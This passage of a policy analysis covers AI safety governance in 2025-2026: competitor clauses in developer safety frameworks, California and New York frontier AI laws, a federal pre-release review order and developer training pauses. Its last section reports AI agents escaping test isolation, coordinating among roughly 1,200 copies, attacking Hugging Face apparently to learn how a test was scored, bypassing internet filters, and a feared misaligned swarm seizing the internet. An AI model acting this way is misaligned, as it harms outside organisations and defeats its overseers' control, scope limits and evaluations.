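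Now suppose that Elm's and Oak's clauses include OpenAI's conditions. Elm must first confirm that Ash's model is dangerous and poorly protected. If the model is open-weight, Elm can easily do this by downloading and testing it. If Ash keeps its model closed and publishes little, Elm may be unable to confirm this. This condition therefore makes the clause easier to invoke over a typical Chinese open-weight model than over a closed American one.

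Elm must also stay more protective than Ash, so it cannot go down to 70 percent. But OpenAI's wording sets no minimum difference. Elm could go to 75 percent and Oak to 80, and the attacker's chance would still reach 58 percent if the safeguards fail independently. If Ash later cut its safeguards again, the others could then weaken theirs further.

Only the condition on overall risk could stop the process at Elm. Dropping to 75 percent would raise the attacker's chance from 34 to 48 percent, which is a significant increase. But if Ash's model would already have answered every request that got past Elm, the condition would permit the cut. The decision therefore depends on Elm's estimate of how much the failures overlap, which Elm has to make while it is losing customers to Ash. The duty to acknowledge the change publicly helps because outsiders can dispute the estimate, though they can't overrule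 it.

Ash could be in Hangzhou or San Francisco without changing any of these numbers.

### Whether anyone has used a clause

No developer is known to have invoked a competitor clause. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". It repeated those words in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic had therefore given up its pledge in anticipation of what rivals might do.

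OpenAI would have to announce any use of its own clause, and no such announcement is known. By July 2026 it had at least an arguable case for using the clause, because British and American government testers had found that Chinese open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, were only months behind the frontier in cyberattack capability. OpenAI would first have had to establish that one of those models had reached its High threshold, and it is less clear whether any had.

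In August, by contrast, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards throughout training, although it could have used the Chinese models as an excuse to do less. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capability, as well as a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, although it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing they need. OpenAI also paused some training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

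When OpenAI published a companion document on its legal duties in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI could use the rewrite to remove the competitor clause or to add the minimum margin that the clause lacks. The passage on baseline risk also needs attention, because OpenAI can use it without telling anyone.

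Anthropic's version 3.4 keeps the three commitments about competitors. In April 2026 the company had added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but this does not oblige it to pause. The commitments to delay apply only to highly capable models, which the July definition describes as models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

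Anthropic revised that definition in July to exclude cases in which AI tools only keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. It reasoned that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. A model could therefore do a great deal of AI research before the commitments apply, whether or not any competitor is close behind.

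## State laws on frontier AI safety

A developer can rewrite its own safety framework at any time, so some state legislators wanted to turn its most important promises into law. California's legislature tried first. In late August 2024, five months before DeepSeek released R1, it passed state senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047.

### SB 1047 and the campaign against it

The final text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with large modifications of such models. Before a developer began training one, it had to:

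- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers;
- make sure it could shut the model down completely;
- write, publish and follow a safety protocol that included tests for "critical harm", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage.

The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026 it would also have to hire an independent auditor every year.

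Biden's executive order had only required companies to report, but SB 1047 could have delayed or stopped a launch. The bill's opponents therefore had a stronger argument than the order's critics that safety rules would slow American developers down.

Andreessen Horowitz set up a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, and warned there that California's AI regulation bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. A group of entrepreneurs and researchers made a similar prediction in an open letter. Catherine Thorbecke replied in a Taipei Times column that China had advanced rapidly under much heavier oversight than any in the United States.

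In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was therefore the worst time to burden American developers. It cited only one newspaper article as evidence. It also warned that developers might leave for other states and countries, including China. But a developer that moved to Texas would still be American, so California would lose out without the American lead shrinking. A developer seems unlikely to move to China to escape a Californian auditor, since Beijing has security assessments of its own.

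Most of the letter was not about China. The firm, which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, argued that the bill would cover startups, expose their founders to perjury charges, disadvantage open models and violate the Constitution. Legislators removed the perjury provision before they passed the bill. That change answered a complaint about criminal liability, which was unrelated to competition with China.

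### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and he worried about curtailing innovation.

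Newsom did not mention China or any other foreign competitor. He rejected the view that California should leave the national security risks of AI alone, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

Newsom probably had reasons for his veto beyond those he stated. His objection that the bill covered only the largest models cannot have been decisive, because a year later he signed a law that also covers only the largest models. The most likely other reason is opposition from companies that employ many Californians. According to Transformer, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all either lobbied against the bill or belonged to trade groups that did, though a member of a trade group need not share all its positions. Newsom could also have heard the China argument in private and left it out of his veto message.

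### The moratorium and the December 2025 order

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, who had warned in 2024 that Biden's regulation could make America lose its global leadership in AI, championed the moratorium in the Senate. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

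The margin overstates the opposition, because senators who had favoured the moratorium had little reason to keep supporting it once it was certain to fail. Cruz himself voted to remove it. Even so, the moratorium's supporters could not hold a majority only five months after R1's release, when fear of Chinese AI was unusually strong in Washington.

After Congress refused to block state AI laws, Trump tried to do so by executive order. In November 2025 he wrote on his social network that without a single federal standard China would easily catch up in AI. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from a federal broadband programme.

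President Trump linked China to state AI rules in a post before he issued the order, but it is unclear whether he would have issued it anyway. In the same post he complained about "woke AI" and said that state regulation threatened economic growth. His Action Plan had already told agencies in July to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. He had reason enough to issue the order because he disliked AI regulation and had just lost a vote in Congress, though competition with China was a more popular justification.

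The order could not repeal any state law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that the president has no authority to do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state AI laws. EPIC argued that the commission did not have that power either.

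Federal pressure still had some effect. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one that mainly requires notices. But the 2024 law dealt mostly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, not with catastrophic risks from frontier models.

Utah appears to be a better example of a state losing a safety rule to federal pressure. HB 286, by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The reported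 White House statements do not mention China, so they do not show how much of the pressure came from fear of China. Fiefia won a seat in the state Senate and plans to reintroduce the bill.

### The money behind preemption

Companies and investors paid for much of the public campaign against state laws. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about the AI race with China. Its chief executive said that uncoordinated state laws would "only slow American innovation and give China an opportunity to surge ahead", according to Transformer.

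That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the AI industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". That money was for all of its work, so the total is a poor measure of how much anyone spent on spreading the China argument. Meta launched two super PACs of its own.

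David Sacks's complaint after DeepSeek released R1 was about Biden's federal executive order, but American Edge applied the same reasoning to state laws.

Some supporters of preemption made arguments that didn't rely on competition with China. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in higher tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's assumptions. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, or about 12 percent. OpenAI's warning about 781 bills that March therefore greatly overstated the number of laws it was likely to face.

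### The federal drafts of 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 June two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft that would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, the leading developers would have faced audits twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). No state required such audits, so the draft combined preemption with a stricter federal safety rule. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the preemption.

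Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from imposing new duties on these developers for risk disclosure, independent audits or incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state frontier safety laws.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. She also wanted audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to floor preemption and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

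At a debate in Washington on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued that inconsistent state rules are expensive, especially for small businesses. He said "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia answered that three years "is a lifetime in AI". At the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no preemption law, and the leading proposal had turned into one that would protect strict state laws.

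### The laws that states adopted

Newsom signed SB 53, California's second attempt at a frontier AI safety law, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). The law's main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who disclose serious dangers.

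New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The table compares that version with the two California measures and draws partly on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | RAISE Act, as first passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes |
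| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. She cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but kept the 72-hour deadline. According to WXXI News, a public broadcaster in New York, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers register from November 2026. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, a similar bill that would require safety reports from AI developers.

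### Why the laws became weaker

SB 53 lacks most of the requirements that made SB 1047 demanding. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals included a shutdown capability, or "kill switch", and independent audits. A developer now has to describe its safeguards, but California sets no minimum standard for them.

Wiener had already written a weaker bill after the veto, based on advice from an expert group that Newsom had appointed. The experts had recommended outside assessments, and in July 2025 an Assembly committee used their report to propose yearly audits starting in 2030. Their advice therefore doesn't explain why the bill no longer included audits by September. Pressure from industry is the most likely explanation, since two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress,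 opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted it amended.

Newsom's *SB 53 Signing Message* (2025) does not mention China. He wrote about balancing innovation with public safety, and encouraged legislators to align the law with any federal standards adopted later while keeping its own standards high. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), promotes California's lead in AI jobs and names Texas and New York as the competitors.

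Governor Hochul presented New York's changes to the RAISE Act as a way to share a standard with California while the federal government failed to act. Her negotiations were private, so someone may have raised competition with China. If she mainly wanted to match California's SB 53, concern about China could have weakened the RAISE Act indirectly by weakening SB 53 first, but there is little evidence that it did.

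### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and in March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state rules on frontier models, citing competition with China. In May 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 315, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. Anthropic's position had changed less, since it had not asked for protection from state rules in 2025.

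Christopher Lehane, who had signed OpenAI's 2025 request, now argued that if enough large states passed similar laws, they "would de facto create a national standard". That same week he proposed a global system for governing AI that might include China. He had described the American lead as narrow and narrowing the year before, and it was still not comfortable. CAISI had just estimated that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind the frontier.

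The legislation changed more between SB 1047 and SB 53 than the competition with China did. SB 1047 could have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model, while SB 53 mostly requires it to publish a safety framework and a system card, which it was already doing. If other states copy California, OpenAI also avoids the conflicting rules it had complained about. According to Axios, developers knew that a national law would be much harder to get. These are good commercial reasons to accept state laws, and they suggest that OpenAI's earlier objection depended more on how the rules would affect its business than on China.

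After OpenAI supported SB 315, super PACs aligned with OpenAI and with Anthropic were still spending millions on opposing candidates. Brockman had helped to launch the best-known of these super PACs.

### The laws without the China argument

People cited competition with China to oppose SB 1047, to support preemption in 2025, and in the election campaigns that followed. Developers had no binding state duties on catastrophic risk when R1 came out, but by December 2026 California's were in force and New York's were due to take effect a month later. This counts against a simple version of the pessimists' forecast, in which talk of China stops safety rules from being made.

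The timing also suggests that fear of China was not Newsom's main reason for vetoing SB 1047. DeepSeek's R1 appeared between the veto in September 2024 and his signing of SB 53 in September 2025, so that fear should have made a safety law harder to sign the second time. He may have been able to sign SB 53 despite R1 because it was so much weaker than SB 1047. But Wiener and the expert group had domestic reasons to propose a lighter law after the veto, and Newsom had called for safety rules in the veto message itself.

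Without the China argument, Newsom would probably still have vetoed SB 1047, because developers and investors had enough other objections and the political influence to press them. SB 53 would probably have contained the same requirements for published frameworks and incident reports, and the same protections for employees. It might also have kept the audits planned for 2030 or had larger fines, but companies dislike both for reasons unrelated to China. The RAISE Act would probably still have followed California.

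The conclusion about SB 1047 is fairly reliable, but the one about the audits is closer to a guess because legislators settled the final text of SB 53 largely in private. The effect on states that passed no law is the most uncertain. Fiefia's bill had passed its committee without opposition before the White House intervened, and other legislators may have decided against introducing bills of their own after seeing what happened to his.

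The laws' effect on practice is limited too. SB 53 lets California punish a company that publishes no safety framework or doesn't follow its own, which matters most for developers with a poor record of publication, such as xAI. But the law does not stop a company from openly weakening its framework. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, eight weeks after the law took effect.

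## The 2026 order on reviewing models before release

State laws such as SB 53 require developers to publish their safety work, but they don't let any official examine a model before its release. The White House took up pre-release review in the spring of 2026 because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced that April. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic withheld it from the public and let only a small group of technology companies and financial institutions use it, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

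That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos, according to *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026). Bessent later led much of the government's response. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites press reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos to more companies. OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable, without the same scrutiny. Officials were already deciding who could use a frontier model, case by case and without published rules.

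Trump's officials and supporters disagreed about what the rules should be. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Meanwhile, the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and the Treasury were competing for control of the testing. Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of the president wanted compulsory tests, but the resulting draft made them voluntary.

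### How the review was to work

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces a leaked copy of the draft. Most of it told agencies to defend their own computer networks and set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, for finding and fixing software flaws. The review of new models took up one section and had four steps:

1. Several agencies would develop a classified test of how well AI models carry out cyber operations, and would set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".
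2. A developer could ask the government whether a model it was still building was covered.
3. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government would choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure could strengthen their defences early.

The section ended with a ban on using it to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

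Press reports generally described the 90 days as a period before public release. In the draft, the period ends when the model is released to the trusted partners, so the public might have waited longer. Ninety days was a maximum, and a developer could have offered one day or not taken part at all. The draft did not require any model to pass an evaluation. Its threshold concerned only cyber capability, so it would not have covered a model that was dangerous solely because it could help make biological weapons.

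Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary review, Kahn reports.

### 21 May 2026

Frazier and Rozenshtein give the fullest account of the day's events. The table adds details from *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026) and Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 19 May, night | The White House begins to give industry details of the order | Unnamed sources |
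| Wednesday 20 May | It invites the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon | Press accounts |
| Wednesday night | David Sacks begins to raise objections | Unnamed sources |
| Thursday 21 May, 6:15 am | Politico still reports that Trump could sign that day | The article itself |
| Thursday morning | Sacks telephones Trump without telling White House staff | Unnamed sources |
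| About three hours before the ceremony | The White House cancels it, with some executives already in the air | Press accounts |
| By 2:15 pm | Trump has told reporters that he postponed the order | On the record |

Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March, but he still attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated there that he would not oppose it. His arguments to Trump are known only second-hand. According to Gizmodo's summary of Politico's account, he made three, only one of which concerned China: companies were already cooperating with the government, a federal review could slow them down and give China an edge, and a voluntary system might one day become compulsory.

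Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from all three men convinced him not to sign. Musk publicly replied, "This is false", and said Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026). Meta gave the same account of Zuckerberg's conversation. Both denials would fit Axios' timing if the calls came late on Thursday morning, after Trump had decided, but they contradict the Washington Post's report. The two executives' role remains unproven, since Musk and Meta had an interest in denying the story and officials embarrassed by the cancellation had an interest in blaming outsiders.

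Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and thought it got in the way. His reason was that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and he didn't want to endanger that lead. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) quotes his remarks at greatest length. In that version, he went on to praise AI for creating jobs and added, "I really thought that could have been a blocker."

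Unnamed sources gave other explanations. One told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", and that the order was "just something doomers wanted" ("doomers" is a mocking name for people who fear an AI catastrophe). This fits with Trump's Oval Office event the same day about loosening a federal rule on refrigerants, which was unrelated to Chinese AI.

Some of Nextgov's sources said instead that several invited chief executives could not attend. That might explain why Trump called off a ceremony, but he could have signed the order without them, and their absence does not explain why he criticised the text.

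Industry also had narrower complaints. A source asked Axios why the Treasury should lead the work on software flaws when it had no obvious expertise, and whether 90 days of American access would stop developers from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. Trump did not say which "aspects" he disliked, so they could have included any of these.

### The draft and the signed order

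Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) called it "a scaled-back version" of the draft he had rejected, but Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called it "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. Readers can compare the text of the signed order, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, with the draft clause by clause.

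| Clause | Leaked draft | Change in the signed order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | The US leads because it refuses to stifle innovation with regulation | None of substance |
| 2. Government systems | Stronger cyber defences, a Treasury-led clearinghouse, more hiring | None of substance |
| 3. Officials consulted on the review | Include the director of NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI | Now the Commerce Secretary, acting through that director |
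| 3(a). Classified test | NSA director decides which models are covered | None |
| 3(b). Early government access | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| 3(b). Trusted partners | Developer and government choose them together | None |
| 3(c). Ban on licensing | Covers development, publication, release and distribution | None |
| 4. Crime | Priority for prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | None |
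| 5. General provisions | Creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court | None of substance |

Pompilio is right about the text. Apart from the two changes in section 3, the differences are minor, such as "U.S." for "United States". BGR is right that Trump cut the maximum period of early access by two thirds, and its analysis also says he signed "practically the same document". The leaked copy is dated only "May XX", so the version on Trump's desk on 21 May could have differed slightly. It probably had the same 90-day limit, because Politico reported that figure on the morning of the ceremony.

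The new period looks like a compromise, since some in the industry had pushed for 14 days. The Commerce Secretary's new role probably reflects the contest between departments more than worry about China.

Sacks praised the signed order. In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he answered the fear that it could turn into a licensing system by pointing out that it "expressly forbids" one. The draft had contained exactly the same ban, so if the ban was enough to reassure him in June, it should have been enough in May. Sean Cooksey, BGR's managing director and a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war".

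The order does not repeat Trump's complaint about the lead. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), promises that the United States will "dominate globally", but it doesn't name China either.

### From the order to actual reviews

The agencies had 60 days to design the review. Before they finished, the government intervened twice in the release of frontier models. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to remove them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On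 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for broad release.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing, because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and could hardly refuse. This is plausible, but OpenAI had supported voluntary review in May and might have agreed anyway. Either way, officials delayed a leading American model within weeks of Trump's warning that voluntary review could hinder America's lead. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted that without the order, the government would get access through back channels on terms it set case by case. The order was in force by June, but the government still did this.

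A White House official said the framework was complete by its 1 August deadline but would not describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff presented it to companies on 4 August. The order had told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", but sources in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before that meeting.

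The Cato Institute (2026), which favours free markets, criticised the plan to keep the covered companies, the criteria and the trusted partners secret. A coalition of groups from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objects to the secrecy partly on competition grounds, because the large companies had seen the rules and most open-source developers had not. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework as of 10 September.

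There is therefore no public list of the developers that joined the framework or the models the government reviewed under it. GPT-5.6 is not one of those models, because OpenAI released it before the framework existed. CAISI already had testing agreements with five developers, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May. Semafor expected the new framework to resemble the testing under those agreements.

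However, CAISI may have become less open. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. CAISI published assessments of Chinese models in July, so the instruction either came later or didn't apply to them. The instruction would further limit the already small public record on American models.

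On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An audit by a firm the company hires is a different kind of check from a government test, and the accord makes neither a condition of release.

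### What the postponement cost

Trump stopped the order and on the same day gave the American lead over China as his reason. No decision-maker in the earlier cases connected China so directly with a safety measure. If the accounts of Sacks's call are right, Trump had also heard the China argument before he decided, whereas Sacks used DeepSeek R1 to defend the repeal of Biden's order after it had happened.

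It is much less clear that Trump would have signed on 21 May if nobody had mentioned China. He disliked regulation anyway, and Sacks had given him two other objections. His signing on 2 June also makes it hard to believe that fear of losing the lead was decisive, since the lead cannot have changed much in 12 days and the review he approved was the same one with a shorter limit. Perhaps the longer limit had worried him, or Bessent and his allies persuaded him to sign. Trump has not explained his decision in public. The China argument probably helped delay the order and may have helped shorten the review, but it did not stop the government from adopting one.

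If Trump had signed the order on 21 May, the framework would have been due on 20 July, 12 days before the actual deadline of 1 August. CAISI's agreements remained in place throughout, and no developer is known to have cut its testing or safeguards because of the postponement. The delay could at most have prevented the review of a model released in those 12 days, and only if its developer would have volunteered it.

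The shorter limit could matter more because it applies to every covered model. The framework now provides for 30 days, so the government loses 60 days of review if a developer would have given it the full 90, but loses nothing if the developer would have offered only two weeks. Nobody outside the process knows which case is more common.

A shorter review period need not mean less work on each model. Frazier and Rozenshtein noted six releases in three months. At that pace, if every model were covered and reviewed for the full 90 days, the government would be testing about six models at any time. With 30 days, it would be testing about two, so the same staff could spend three times as many hours a day on each model, and the total hours per model would stay the same.

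The length of a review also matters in itself, though. One tester discovered some of GPT-4's capabilities only after two months. Thirty days would have been too short to find them, unless the government kept testing after the trusted partners had the model, which the order does not rule out.

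## The 2026 calls to slow frontier development

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on 16 July 2026, giving opponents of the voluntary review a new argument while federal agencies were still designing it. The next day David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, called it "concerning" that a Chinese model had taken first place on Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models on web programming. He complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. Axios suggested he might have been responding to Anthropic's proposal, made five weeks earlier, to let the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests.

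Sacks had used DeepSeek R1 in the same way eighteen months earlier, and both times he gave no evidence that American rules had helped a Chinese developer catch up. Officials had delayed GPT-5.6 for a couple of weeks that summer, far too late to explain Kimi K3, which was released on 16 July. British and American government testers also found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models at attacking a simulated network. The White House still finished its review framework two weeks later.

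### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

On the day Moonshot released Kimi K3, Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

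Both companies then stopped some of their work. In the table below, reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model's successful attempts at a task, and pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text.

| Made public | Developer | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Possible Critical cyber capability; the Hugging Face attack |
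| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks, and cyber tests by outsiders | Several weeks for the training tasks | Better alignment and security |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | No end date given | More safeguards needed after agents got past restrictions |
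| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| 26 October and 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Security of the model's weights; alignment |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the dates of its August pauses. Press accounts differ on what prompted the September pause. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had bypassed internet filters on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press pointed to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

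Of the delays with a stated minimum length, Anthropic's is the longest. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company wanted to clean up its reinforcement learning data and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. According to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026), smaller-scale research continued, and Anthropic called the delay preventive. The delay came nine months after the company dropped its pledge to pause.

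Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training begins. Anthropic also kept selling new models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares. But the company had already disclosed the delay in its October filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk, and even Tech Trenches believes something was moved. How much the delay hurt Anthropic is harder to establish. OpenAI says its own September pause came at a "real competitive cost" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)), but this too rests on the company's word.

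OpenAI's August pause is close to a clear exception to the pessimists' prediction that no developer would slow down alone. No law required the pause, and no rival is known to have promised to match it. OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop, because its agents had just attacked another company and might do so again, but pausing was still a sacrifice. None of the stated reasons for these pauses involved China.

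### Amodei's limit on slowing down

In early September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published a milder appeal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models because AI had started helping to build its successors, which had drastically sped up progress since the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

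Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this by itself.
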